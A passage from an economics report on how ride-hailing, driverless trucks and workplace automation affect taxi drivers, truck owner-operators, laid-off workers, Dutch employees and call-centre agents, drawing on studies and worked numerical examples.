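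In an average year, about 58 of every 100,000 people aged 14 or over became self-employed drivers. Each extra year of Uber's presence added about 38 to that number in cities without a cap on taxis and 46 in cities with one, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The increase was smaller in New York, at 31, probably because app drivers there needed a taxi commission licence, a 24-hour course, a drug test, a medical exam and a commercially licensed car.

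Most newcomers drove on the side. Of those who started in 2016, 75% also had a wage job that year, up from 52% in 2013. The 2016 starters made an average profit of $2,110, compared with $7,190 for people who had started in 2011. Their actual earnings after costs were probably higher, because the tax allowance for mileage is generous. Losing a job in a mass layoff also raised the chance of becoming a driver, by 23% of the average rate one year after Uber arrived in a city and by 79% four years after.

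Existing taxi drivers had a harder time, though how much harder varied by city. Abraham and colleagues followed people who were already driving in 2009 and 2010 and split them roughly in half, at $12,000 of yearly profit. The table multiplies the study's yearly estimates by four to show Uber's effect four years after it arrived.

| | No cap on taxis | Cap on taxis | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners' chance of leaving the trade in a year | +6.6 points | +4.4 points | +1.4 points |
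| Low earners' yearly profit, if they stayed | −$640 | about $0 | +$920 |
| High earners' yearly profit, if they stayed | −$1,200 | −$410 | +$920 |

The 6.6-point rise is large, since 15.7% of the low earners left in an average year. High earners did not become more likely to leave. Most of the low earners whom Uber pushed out don't seem to have found other paid work. NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that few took other jobs. In the revised version, Uber raised the chance of leaving paid work altogether by only somewhat less than the chance of leaving the trade.

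Drivers who stayed may also have worked harder for less pay. Judging by the expenses they claimed, those in cities without a cap were driving about 80 more miles a week four years after Uber arrived, though this estimate is rough because expenses include tolls and fees as well as mileage.

The study doesn't establish why a taxi cap protected drivers. One possibility is that capped cities had too few taxis, so Uber attracted people who had been unable to get one. Another is that the owners of medallions, the permits that the cap makes scarce, absorbed the loss. Many drivers in capped cities lease their cabs from these owners. Suppose a driver takes in $250 a shift, pays $110 for the lease and $40 for fuel, and keeps $100. If Uber cuts her takings to $230 and makes drivers harder to find, the owner may have to lower the lease to $90, and she still keeps $100. Drivers who owned their medallions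 had nobody to absorb the loss for them, and their yearly profit doesn't include any fall in the medallion's price. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that medallions were putting their owners in debt.

The evidence has other limits. Uber went to the biggest cities first, and the researchers can adjust for lasting differences between places and for recent job growth, but not for every local trend. Taxi drivers who switched to Uber count as having stayed in the trade. The data end in 2016, before the number of drivers doubled again.

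### Managing drivers without employing them

A taxi company that employs its drivers needs managers to assign trips, set schedules, check drivers' behavior and dismiss bad drivers. A ride-hailing app does much of this without a human manager.

The app offers each trip to a nearby driver and sets the fare. GPS records the route, so a driver who takes a long detour for profit leaves evidence. Passengers rate the service, and the company can remove drivers whose average falls too low. If an app averaged the last 500 ratings and removed anyone below 4.6 out of 5, a driver who otherwise got only fives could receive 50 one-star ratings without falling below the cutoff. Passengers can rate more trips than any supervisor could watch, but they may mark a driver down because of traffic or prejudice.

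A ride-hailing company schedules drivers through pay. When too few are working in an area, it raises pay there and waits for more to log on. It can't order anyone to work on a Friday night, but in a large city the higher pay attracts enough drivers.

Ride-hailing apps give the company much of the control an employer has, while leaving drivers free to choose their hours. This arrangement helps the company argue that it isn't an employer. In a 2014 survey of 601 Uber drivers, cited by Abraham and colleagues and co-written by an Uber economist, 87% said that being their own boss and setting their own schedule was a reason for driving, and 91% said they wanted more income.

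### Why the two technologies pushed in opposite directions

Trip recorders and ride-hailing apps both made drivers easier to monitor, but they recorded different things, and the vehicle had a different role in each business.

Carriers wanted to own trucks so that they could decide where each truck went next, but on long hauls they held back because they feared careless driving. Trip recorders protected the trucks by letting carriers check the driving, so carriers bought the trucks and hired the drivers. Ride-hailing apps, by contrast, mainly protect passengers. The company has little reason to check how drivers treat their cars, because drivers pay for the repairs.

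Ride-hailing companies could have used the same phones to monitor cars of their own, but owning cars would have cost them more than using the drivers' cars. Suppose a car costs $8,000 a year to own, before fuel. Someone who drives for Uber 15 hours a week would probably have the car anyway, for shopping and commuting. If Uber owned it and used it only for those 780 hours a year, the car would cost more than $10 per hour of driving. A heavy truck, by contrast, has no private use and can work full time.

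A refused job also does much less harm to a ride-hailing platform than to a trucking company. When an Uber driver declines a trip, the app offers it to another driver a few minutes away. A trucking company may lose a load if its only driver in the area turns it down. Better coordination alone can therefore support the use of contractors, but only where there are plenty of drivers nearby.

When the company that sells the rides also owns the cars, it has strong reasons to supervise the people who handle them. Alto, for example, owns its cars and employs its drivers. But many Chinese ride-hailing drivers rent their cars without being employees, so ownership alone doesn't determine the type of contract.

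### Who owns a driverless truck

Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, runs driverless trucks on motorways in the American south-west. Its network links Dallas, Houston, Laredo, Fort Worth, El Paso and Phoenix, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*. Early in 2026 a person still rode in the cab. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported in July that the company had since launched a second generation of trucks, and that its manufacturing partner Roush aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026.

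Aurora's driverless trucking business is small so far. Its vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), about as far as four or five truckers drive in a year at 100,000 miles each. Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. It planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, bringing in revenue at a rate of about $80 million a year, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected 2027 revenue to be 150% above its level in late 2026.

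Those targets imply that each truck replaces roughly two drivers. Revenue of $80 million from 200 trucks is $400,000 per truck, or 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile. The fleet of 200 would do the work of about 400 of the roughly two million Americans who drive heavy trucks.

Aurora sells its service in two ways, and they differ in who owns the truck:

- **Aurora as the carrier.** Aurora holds the operating licence, controls and insures the truck, and aims to earn more than $2 a mile.
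- **Aurora as the driver.** The customer buys and runs the truck and subscribes to the driving system, for which Aurora aims to charge at least 85 cents a mile.

Aurora plans to move customers towards subscriptions from 2027. The first big test is due to be the trucking company Hirschbach Motor Lines, which plans to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028 under a memorandum of understanding signed in April.

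At the lowest of those prices, subscribing is cheaper for any carrier that can run the rest of the truck for less than $1.15 a mile ($2 minus 85 cents). Baker and Hubbard's reasoning also supports subscribing. Software won't speed to make time for a long break, so care of the engine no longer depends on who owns the truck. Knowing where the next load is remains valuable, and an established carrier with many customers is likely to know that better than a technology company. Subscriptions also spare Aurora the cost of buying thousands of trucks. It spent $225 million in cash in the second quarter and had nearly $1.2 billion left.

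### Aurora's remote staff

Aurora's remote assistance specialists are employees in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Like Waymo's agents, they only give advice, such as how to handle an unusual road closure. If nobody answers a request, the truck should get to safety on its own, for example by leaving the motorway.

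Specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days one week and three the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. Covering one desk around the clock takes 14 shifts a week, so each desk needs four people. Aurora doesn't publish how many desks it has. At Waymo's ratio of one agent on duty for 43 vehicles, 200 trucks would need five desks and about 20 people, compared with the 400 truckers whose work the trucks would do. This is only a rough guide, because trucks on motorways may need help more or less often than taxis in cities.

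Aurora records every session under the specialist's ID and tracks each person's performance. This is closer monitoring than any trip recorder allowed, and the specialists own none of the equipment, so the trucking evidence suggests they would be payroll employees.

Aurora has retrained existing staff as specialists, including former truckers with commercial licences who had operated its vehicles. But these drivers already worked for Aurora, so their moves don't show that truckers who lose work elsewhere can get such jobs. The post requires only an ordinary American licence, a clean record and five years of driving history, so former truckers would compete with many other applicants. Aurora also supports an apprenticeship scheme in Dallas that trains people in repair, diagnostics and sensor calibration.

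### What it may mean for owner-operators

Driverless trucks are starting with long motorway runs, where owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks) have been most common. In 1992 owner-operators drove 13.9% of trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, three times their share on trips under 50 miles. If driverless trucks take over the long runs and leave local collections and deliveries to people, the remaining trucking jobs are more likely to be held by employees. However, these shares are more than thirty years old, and some short-haul work, notably at ports, relies heavily on owner-operators.

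An owner-operator can lose income before she loses any loads, because cheaper competition pushes down freight rates. Suppose she drives 100,000 miles a year at $2 a mile, spends 80 cents a mile on fuel, tyres and repairs, and pays $50,000 a year for the truck and insurance. She keeps $70,000. If rates fall by 10%, she keeps $50,000.

If the owner-operator bought a driverless truck instead, it might cover 200,000 miles a year and earn $400,000. Running costs at 80 cents a mile would take $160,000 of that, and the subscription another $170,000. If the more expensive truck cost $60,000 a year, she would have $10,000 left without doing any driving, and nothing if rates fell by 5 cents a mile. A company with 500 such trucks could live on that margin, so on these figures an owner-operator would need a fleet to make a living from driverless trucks.

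An owner-operator also has more to lose than an employee if long-haul work disappears. Like other contractors, she usually has no unemployment insurance. A company driver hands the truck back to the carrier, but an owner-operator may still owe money on a truck that has lost value for the same reason she lost the work. If she owes $80,000 on a truck that now sells for $60,000, she still owes $20,000 after selling it. Taxi drivers who had borrowed to buy medallions faced the same problem when Uber arrived.

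None of this is likely to happen quickly at Aurora's present size. Paxton argues that carriers struggle to hire truckers despite good wages. If so, the first few hundred driverless trucks may mostly fill vacant jobs. The orders for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test, especially if carriers like Hirschbach hire fewer owner-operators as the trucks arrive.

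## Laid-off employees who turn to gig work

Abraham and colleagues found that after Uber began operating in a city, people who lost a job in a mass layoff were more likely to become drivers. If these drivers return to payroll jobs after a few months, robotaxis threaten a source of emergency income that many employees may need one day. If they never return, the layoff has moved them permanently from employment to gig work.

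### Temporary work before the apps

Farber (1999), in *Alternative and Part-Time Employment Arrangements as a Response to Job Loss*, matched two sets of American household surveys from the mid-1990s. In the first set, people reported whether they had lost a job in the previous three years through a business decision, such as closing a plant. In the second, a year later, the same people reported what kind of work they had. The matched sample covered 45,063 people, of whom 4,102 had lost a job.

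About a quarter of the people who had lost jobs were not working at the later survey. Those who were working were 4.1 percentage points more likely than similar people to be in temporary work, which Farber defines to include agency work, on-call work and work for contract firms. They were no more likely to be independent contractors, except for those with at least 16 years of education, who were about 1.8 points more likely. So in the 1990s most employees who lost a job and found work were employees again, some on less secure terms.

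Two years after losing a job, 11.9% of those working were in temporary work, and the share was about 4 points lower among people who had lost theirs four years earlier. By then job losers were as likely as anyone else to have a regular job. This pattern suggests that temporary work was a step toward regular employment, because the gap should not shrink with time if job losers were just people who tend to drift between temporary jobs. Farber's figures probably understate temporary work because the survey reached people at least 14 months after the loss and missed anyone who had already left temporary work.

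Katz and Krueger (2017), in *The Role of Unemployment in the Rise in Alternative Work Arrangements*, looked at people sooner after unemployment than Farber did. They followed 13,387 workers from February 2004 to February 2005. People who were unemployed at the start were 12 percentage points more likely a year later to be in "alternative work", which covers contractors and freelancers as well as Farber's temporary workers. In a sample of 1,054 people followed from 2013 to 2015, the gap was 17 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Unlike Farber, they found more independent contracting after unemployment. This may be because they looked earlier, or because they included everyone who was out of work, not only people whose employers had cut their jobs.

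Even so, they calculated that unemployment explained little of the growth in alternative work. The share of people who were unemployed at some point in a year was 2.6 points higher in 2006–2015 than in the previous decade. Multiplying that by 17% gives a rise of only 0.4 points in alternative work, out of the 5.1 points they were trying to explain. But they later concluded, in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), that the rise had been modest. If it was one or two points, 0.4 points would be a fifth to two-fifths of it.

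### Laid-off workers with and without Uber

*Gig Labor* (Fos, Hamdi and colleagues, 2021) provides the most detailed evidence on the apps. It is a draft of a study that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2025. Hamdi works for Equifax, the credit bureau that supplied the data. Equifax also handles unemployment claims for many employers, so it has records of when and why people lost their jobs, whether they drew benefits, how much they owed and whether they had missed payments. The researchers selected about 263,000 layoffs from 2011 to 2016 that employers had attributed to lack of work or to trouble at the firm, such as a shortage of cash, and followed each person for a year before and a year after the layoff.

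Uber gave the researchers its launch dates in about 120 metropolitan areas but no list of drivers, so they used car age to separate people who could have driven for Uber from those who couldn't. Uber generally required a four-door car less than 15 years old, and the study compares owners of cars aged 10 to 15 with owners of cars aged 15 to 20. Neither the launch dates nor the car rule is enough alone, because Uber launched in big cities first and people with older cars tend to differ in other ways. The study therefore combines both with the timing of the layoff. The invented figures below illustrate the method, using the rise in the share of people behind on their debts after a layoff.

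| | Car aged 10–15 | Car aged 15–20 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| City without Uber | +2.0 points | +2.5 points | −0.5 |
| City with Uber | +1.9 points | +2.9 points | −1.0 |

After a layoff, owners of newer cars do better than owners of older cars by 0.5 points where Uber does not operate and by 1.0 point where it does. Only the extra 0.5 points count as Uber's effect. A local boom could produce this extra difference only if it helped owners of 14-year-old cars more than owners of 16-year-old cars, and only after a layoff. The extra difference did not appear in the two years before Uber arrived.

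These are the draft's actual estimates for the year after a layoff:

| | Average after a layoff | Effect of Uber | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws unemployment benefits in a given month | 4.49% | −0.17 points | −3.8% |
| Benefits per month, counting people who get none | $22.52 | −$1.83 | −8.1% |
| Total debt | $67,962 | −$789 | −1.2% |
| Behind on any debt | 13.7% | −0.52 points | −3.8% |
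| Behind on a credit card | 7.3% | −0.51 points | −7.1% |

The published version has similar numbers. According to the Foster School of Business's *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net*, laid-off workers with access to Uber had $689 less debt and were 3.3% less likely to draw benefits and 4.9% less likely to be behind on payments.

These effects may be implausibly large, even though they look small. They are averages over everyone with a suitable car, including people who never drove. Driving can at most eliminate a driver's missed payments, so if drivers were otherwise typical, at least 4.9% of the eligible owners must have driven to bring the average down by 4.9%. Abraham and colleagues counted 683,000 self-employed drivers in the whole country in 2016, under half a percent of working Americans. Laid-off people would have had to be about ten times as likely to drive as workers in general.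 That isn't impossible, and fewer drivers would be enough if they were the people most at risk of missing payments.

The draft's month-by-month graph is another reason for caution, because it is hard to reconcile with an average gap of 0.17 percentage points over the year. It shows that laid-off owners of eligible cars were about two points less likely to draw benefits in the month of the layoff, and that the gap lasted around six months. Jordan Nickerson, one of the researchers, told the Foster School of Business that they could not properly gauge the size of the effect without Uber's records. The direction of the effect is more convincing, since it also appears when the researchers compare car owners in general with people who don't own a car.

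### Why low benefits suggest a stopgap

Uber could give laid-off people work for a few months while they look for a regular job, or it could become their new job. Researchers tried to tell these apart by looking at unemployment benefits, which typically replace about half of a worker's old wage, up to a weekly cap. In January 2014 the cap was $235 in Mississippi and $679 in Massachusetts.

A laid-off worker who used to earn $800 a week could draw $235 a week in unemployment benefits in Mississippi and $400 in Massachusetts. Drivers grossed about $19 an hour in October 2015, so if car expenses take half of that, 30 hours of driving leaves her $285. She would make more from driving than from benefits in Mississippi, but less in Massachusetts. She can't legally collect both in full, because states reduce benefits once weekly earnings pass a low threshold, such as $50 in Georgia.

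Laid-off workers who see Uber as a stopgap have good reason to compare driving with unemployment benefits, because both would cover the same few months. Six months of benefits matter much less to those who plan to drive for years. Fos and colleagues found that Uber's effects on benefit claims and missed payments were statistically significant only in states with benefit caps below the median, and that its effect on debt was larger there too.

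The test isn't decisive. For debt and missed payments, the difference between the two groups of states was at or near the usual threshold for statistical significance. For benefit claims, the difference could easily be due to chance, even though claims should most directly reflect people switching between benefits and driving.

Two other results also suggest that laid-off workers use Uber as a stopgap. About 135,000 people in the sample were back on another employer's payroll within a year, and Uber still affected their claims, debts and missed payments, though mostly by less. The effects were similar in better-off postcodes, where the average household income was about $134,000 and fewer people would plan a career in driving. An earlier draft found the strongest effects where unemployment had risen most, according to MIT Sloan.

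Uber may also have given people time to hold out for a better job. Those who returned to a payroll took about a week (0.24 months) longer to do so, and then earned $81 a month more. At the sample's average pay of $3,103 a month, the extra week cost about $745, which the higher pay would recover in about nine months. The researchers warn against relying on this result because their data covered only new jobs at employers that shared payroll records with Equifax.

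### Income in years two to four

A study that stops 12 months after the layoff cannot show whether people who drive for a while fall behind later. Emilie Jackson of Michigan State University, one of Garin's co-authors, used American tax data to find out. Her 2019 working paper, *Availability of the Gig Economy and Long Run Labor Supply Effects for the Unemployed*, followed people who had received unemployment benefits. According to Fos and colleagues, the paper found that access to gig work raised their income in the first year, but they earned less than expected in years two to four. Jackson's explanation is that some people didn't go back to traditional jobs.

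Gig work can therefore raise someone's income in the first year and still leave her with less money overall. If it adds $3,000 to her income that year but lowers it by $1,500 in each of the next three, she is $1,500 worse off after four years. She might still be glad of it if the $3,000 came when she was about to lose her flat, but less so if she could have borrowed the money cheaply. Some people may also accept a lower income in return for choosing their own hours, as many contractors say they do.

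The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they cover different people. Fos and colleagues' finding of higher pay covers only people who returned to a payroll, while Jackson's average includes those who didn't. Jackson also began with people who drew unemployment benefits, which leaves out those who drove instead of claiming, the group that Fos and colleagues detect. Jackson's evidence on how long people stay in gig work is stronger because it covers four years.

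Kawano and LaLumia found that benefits replaced about 32% of the wages a household lost to unemployment, and all other non-wage income replaced a further 9%. Self-employment income rose soon after the job loss and stayed higher for several years. Self-employment includes plumbers and shopkeepers as well as Uber drivers, so this shows only that many people who start working for themselves after a layoff keep doing so for some time.

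### How many people fall back on gig work

*Is New Platform Work Different from Other Freelancing?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2020) finds that people tend to start both platform work and ordinary freelancing around a large drop in their other income. The pandemic caused such drops on a large scale. Nearly 2.1 million people started platform work in 2020, double the number in 2019, and another 3.1 million started in 2021 while more than a million left, according to NBER's *The Evolving Role of Gig Work during the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Not all of these new workers had been laid off, since lockdowns also created a lot of delivery work.

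Official unemployment figures miss some of this gig work. The economists Anat Bracha and Mary Burke identified people whom the government's questions would class as unemployed or outside the labour force, then asked them about specific activities, such as cleaning houses or driving for Uber. Some were earning money, according to Axios' *America's gig workers are hiding in plain sight* (2023). Visionary Finance's *Workers Turn to Uber and DoorDash as Traditional Jobs Evaporate*, a weak source, reports that Goldman Sachs put the share at 15%. It adds that gig hours rose most in metropolitan areas where payroll growth had slowed.

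Some laid-off people sell their work online instead. When unemployment rises in an American county, its residents offer more labour on online freelance markets, and the increase is larger in counties where residents are younger and better educated and have better internet access. An office worker who can edit text or build a spreadsheet can do this, while a warehouse worker is more likely to need a car for gig work.

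### A model of gig work as insurance

None of these studies can show what happens to the whole economy when everyone has gig work to fall back on. *Essays on Self-employment, the Gig Economy, and Labor Market Policy* (Choi, 2025) addresses this with a model in which workers differ in skill and savings, and any of them can lose a job. They can then stay unemployed, start a traditional business if they have the money and a good opportunity, or do gig work, which is easy to enter but pays badly. Choi matched the model to American data and compared it with a version without gig work.

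In the model, gig work lowers unemployment and everyone gains, especially unemployed people who don't qualify for benefits. But output falls because some people do low-productivity work. In a recession, gig work limits the rise in unemployment at first, but it then slows the recovery because gig workers search less hard for jobs. This resembles Jackson's finding that income rises early and falls behind later.

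In the model, gig work also raises wages for employees who never do it, because a better alternative strengthens their bargaining position. Suppose a job produces $30 an hour, the worker's next best option is worth $10, and the worker and the firm split the difference evenly. The wage is $20. If gig work raises the next best option to $12, the wage rises to $21. Firms then make less from each hire and advertise fewer vacancies, which is one drawback of gig work.

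### What robotaxis would take away

If robotaxis reduce drivers' pay, they would partly reverse these effects. In the bargaining example, if the gig option falls back from $12 to $10, the employee's wage falls from $21 to $20, even though she has never driven for Uber. People who are laid off and need gig work lose much more.

The laid-off driver described earlier takes in $570 a week, spends half of it on the car and clears $285. If robotaxis take a fifth of her trips and her costs don't change, as in the earlier example of a driver with a car loan, she takes in $456 and clears $171. In Mississippi she would then be better off on benefits at $235 a week, if she qualifies. State benefits would replace part of the income she used to earn through the apps. Different versions of Fos and colleagues' study estimate that Uber saves the benefit system from $492 million to $1.5 billion a year.

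In a hypothetical city where 10,000 people with suitable cars are laid off in a year, those who take up gig driving do it for 32 weeks, roughly the average time out of work in the study's re-employment sample. At $114 a week, each loses about $3,650. The total depends on how many drive, which nobody has measured directly. The table uses three possible shares: a cautious 1%, the 4.9% minimum implied by the published effect on missed payments, and Goldman's 15%, which is too high for driving alone because it covers every kind of gig work.

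| Share of laid-off people who drive | Number of people | Income lost to robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $0.4 million |
| 4.9% | 490 | $1.8 million |
| 15% | 1,500 | $5.5 million |

The people in this table worked in offices, shops and warehouses before they were laid off, so a survey taken then would not have counted any of them as professional drivers.

The people with the most to lose are those who can't claim unemployment benefits or have used them up. In Fos and colleagues' sample, only about 13% of laid-off workers drew any benefits in the following year, although some of the rest had found work quickly. Most states pay benefits for at most about six months. Li, Dillahunt and Rosenblat (2019) report that about 20% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for longer than that.

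Laid-off workers can still turn to food delivery, which robotaxis don't replace. But drivers who lose passenger trips to robotaxis will move to the delivery apps too, and in a recession many newly laid-off people will join them.

If gig work becomes harder to fall back on, governments could compensate with better unemployment insurance. *Occupational Choices, Contingent Work and Unemployment Insurance* calculates that the best level of benefits, after allowing for people who don't claim, is 14.4% of the old wage when gig work is easy to get and 16.9% when it isn't. By that reasoning, benefits should rise if robotaxis make gig work scarce. Governments could also insure gig workers. In a model by Kass (2022), a recent policy that insured gig workers, freelancers and agency staff made people slightly worse off on average (0.08%) when separate taxes funded their insurance and employees' insurance,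 and slightly better off (0.09%) when a single tax funded both.

This evidence covers layoffs in general, and as far as the records show, automation caused few of them. Someone whose firm ran out of cash can look for the same job at a competitor, so she may need to drive for only a few months. A worker replaced by software may need to learn a different trade, because competitors are probably cutting the same job. She would then depend on driving for longer, so Jackson's results for years two to four are more relevant to her. She might also have to compete with robotaxis for passengers.

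## Employees whose employers automate: Dutch firms and call centres

American layoff records rarely show whether automation caused the job loss. Dutch data give better evidence, because company accounts record what firms pay outside specialists for automation, and researchers can link those accounts to records of each employee's later pay, benefits and work. Call centres are a second case, because chatbots now answer many questions that agents used to handle, but there is much less evidence on where those agents go next.

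### Finding the year a firm automated

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey of 35,567 private firms outside finance, covering 2000 to 2016. Spending on automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service, averaged 0.44% of a firm's other costs, or about €1,000 per worker a year. The data don't record which technology a firm bought or what jobs its workers did.

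Firms tend to buy automation in bursts. In the study, a year counts as a spike if the firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on automation, so a firm that normally spent 0.4% would have to spend 1.2%. About 29% of firms had a spike, and most of those had only one. The year of a firm's largest spike is treated as the year it automated.

Bessen and colleagues compared employees whose firms automated at different times, for example an employee whose firm automated in 2003 and one whose firm did so in 2008 or later. Both worked for the kind of firm that automates, but until 2008 only the first employee's firm had done so. Comparing these firms with firms that never automated would be misleading, because automating firms were growing about two percentage points a year faster.

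The study matched the two groups by year, industry and past pay, and followed them from three years before the spike to four years after. The main results cover people who had been at the firm for at least three years before the spike, which leaves out anyone hired in anticipation of the new machines. The automating group had about 100,000 employees and the comparison group had 918,000.

Mergers or new managers could also explain why people left in the years their firms automated. Dropping firms that had merged, split or restructured made little difference. Dropping firms that seemed to have changed management made the losses somewhat smaller, so new managers may account for a little of the effect.

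### A tenth of a year's pay

The table counts the year of the spike as the first of five.

| | Comparison group | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the firm, fifth year | 8.8% | about +4 points |
| Days without a job, five-year total | 82 | +13 |
| Wage income, five-year total | – | −€4,000, or 10% of a year's pay |
| Benefits received, five-year total | – | +€600 |
| Retired early, fifth year | 1.7% | +0.3 points |
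| Self-employed, fifth year | 5.2% | +0.3 points |

Wage losses grew from 1% in the year of the spike to 3% in the fifth year. Employees left gradually, perhaps because Dutch permanent contracts make dismissal expensive or because firms took time to get the new systems working. In the final version of the study, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the total loss at 9% of a year's pay.

This average includes people who kept their jobs and lost nothing. If automation pushed out one worker in ten and those workers bore the whole loss, each would have lost about a year's pay, or €40,000. Benefits replaced only 15% of the lost wages.

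Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to time out of work, since they found no clear fall in daily pay among people who had jobs. But 13 days out of work is less than 4% of a year, which seems to explain only about a third of the loss. An average fall in daily pay of about 1.3% would explain the rest, and a fall that small is hard to detect.

Dutch workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs, in which a firm dismisses at least 30% of its established staff at once, tend to earn less when they find new ones. Bessen and colleagues found no such lasting pay cut after automation. Gradual departures may be easier to recover from, because people can look for work before they leave and don't compete with hundreds of former colleagues for the same vacancies. The average could also hide a pay cut among displaced workers. If one worker in ten was displaced and took a job paying 10% less, average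 daily pay would fall by only 1%. Studies of mass layoffs usually follow the people who lost their jobs, so workers who stayed don't dilute their figures.

Employees over 50 lost the most, about 3.1% of their yearly pay in each of the five years, compared with 1.3% for people in their forties. The over-50s were no more likely to leave than younger colleagues but spent longer out of work afterwards, and they account for all of the extra early retirement. Losses were larger at firms with fewer than 20 staff (3.8% a year) than at firms with 500 or more (1.2%). Many of these differences are only weakly significant or could be due to chance.

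Employees with less than three years at the firm lost no income on average, and automation didn't make them significantly more likely to leave. They may have adapted more easily because less of their skill was specific to the old way of working. But some firms may have hired them with the new system in mind, in which case their outcomes are a poor guide to those of short-tenure workers in general.

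When firms bought a lot of computers at once, their established employees did not lose pay or leave more often. This makes it less likely that the losses after automation come from investment or reorganisation in general.

### Three more self-employed people per thousand

In the fifth year, 52 of every 1,000 established employees in the comparison group were self-employed. Automation raised that to about 55. It also increased early retirement by about the same amount, three per 1,000.

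The three extra self-employed people per 1,000 may not all have left wage work. About 3% of the employees were already self-employed in the year before the spike, when all of them had payroll jobs, so the measure must include side businesses. Wage income excludes earnings from self-employment, so the study overstates the losses of anyone who left a payroll job to work alone. This has little effect on the average, because even if all three in 1,000 had given up wages completely, they would account for about a tenth of the 3% loss in the fifth year.

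For established Dutch employees in these years, automation led to very little self-employment. The result may not apply to an American warehouse worker today. The last firms in the automating group had their spike in 2011, so the study followed their workers only until 2015, before delivery apps were widespread. Until 2015, Dutch workers could also draw unemployment benefits for up to 38 months, far longer than most Americans can. Uber seems to have mattered most to laid-off Americans where benefits were low, so one would expect few people to fall back on gig work in a country where benefits last a long time.

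Automation also creates jobs outside the firm. Bessen and colleagues measured spending on specialist companies that install and run the systems, but they didn't count the jobs this created at those companies. A cashier replaced by a self-service checkout would rarely have been qualified to install one.

### Call centres shrink through unfilled vacancies

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-analytics company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls in the previous 62. The latest fall was the steepest.

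The decline began in rich countries. *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다* (이, 2026), a South Korean news article that singles out call centres and entry-level jobs, reports that Goldman Sachs also found slower job growth since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slump in office hiring can't explain that gap. AI could, but clients may also have moved contracts elsewhere or simplified their websites so that fewer customers need to call.

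Many call-centre agents are employed by vendors, and the large vendors expect AI to reduce their costs. TP, one of the largest, aims to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting measures. The chief executive of TaskUs, another vendor, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

Employers can make most of these savings without layoffs, because so many agents quit. Roughly half leave within a year, according to McKinsey figures in Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. A centre with 1,000 agents would have 500 vacancies a year, and could shrink by 5% by filling only 450 of them. If turnover is that high worldwide, employers could have produced the whole decline since 2023 by leaving about one vacancy in 25 unfilled. The gloomiest forecast in the article, a loss of half of all call-centre jobs within ten years, works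 out at about 7% a year, well below normal turnover.

Contact centres seem to be shrinking by not replacing people who leave, according to Outsource Accelerator, a trade site for the outsourcing industry. Kathy Ross, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication CX Dive that companies were more likely to be redesigning jobs than eliminating them. Chatbots answer the simple, repetitive questions, and software looks up information and writes call summaries for the agents who handle the rest.

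The people who lose out are therefore often applicants who never get a call-centre job. Layoff records don't include them, and neither would a study like the Dutch one, which begins with people who have spent three years at a firm. Some may go straight into gig work, in which case automation would have moved work from payrolls to gig contracts without any individual worker changing status.

### Where former agents go

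Revelio Labs followed people who left call-centre jobs in the middle-income countries it studied. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Another 10.8% moved to technical support, customer success (helping business clients use a product), or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13% higher. The other 39% or so went into other kinds of work. Revelio Labs does not report how many became self-employed or took up gig work.

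The figures also don't separate people whom AI displaced from people who quit for other reasons. Agents were leaving in large numbers long before chatbots, and many presumably moved to similar jobs. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing how former agents do now with how they did in, say, 2019. If the share moving up was also about 11% then, AI has changed how many people can get call-centre jobs but not what they do afterwards.

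Automation could also change who gets a first office job. According to an International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio Labs, the jobs most exposed to automation in poorer countries are few, but they include many of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into secure work. If call centres hire fewer women and young people, those who aren't hired may turn to informal work instead.

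### Growth in the Philippines

Philippine industry figures are hard to reconcile with a global decline in call-centre jobs. The country's call-centre jobs rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million, according to industry association data cited by Rogelberg in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Sellers (2026) notes in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that the country's outsourcing sector is still growing, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that customer support would be "totally gone".

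Global call-centre employment can fall while Philippine employment rises, because companies are automating some calls and moving others abroad. Suppose an American company closes a centre with 1,000 agents, gives half the calls to a chatbot and sends the other half to a vendor in Manila, which hires 500 people at lower wages. American employment falls by 1,000, Philippine employment rises by 500 and total employment falls by 500. Automation and offshoring each account for half of the American losses. The remaining work is still done by employees, but they work for a vendor in another country.

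The two sources also count differently. An industry association can ask its member firms how many people they employ, but it has an interest in showing growth, and business-process firms also do work without calls, such as bookkeeping. Revelio Labs is more neutral but relies largely on online professional profiles, which low-paid agents may not keep.

### Firms that brought people back

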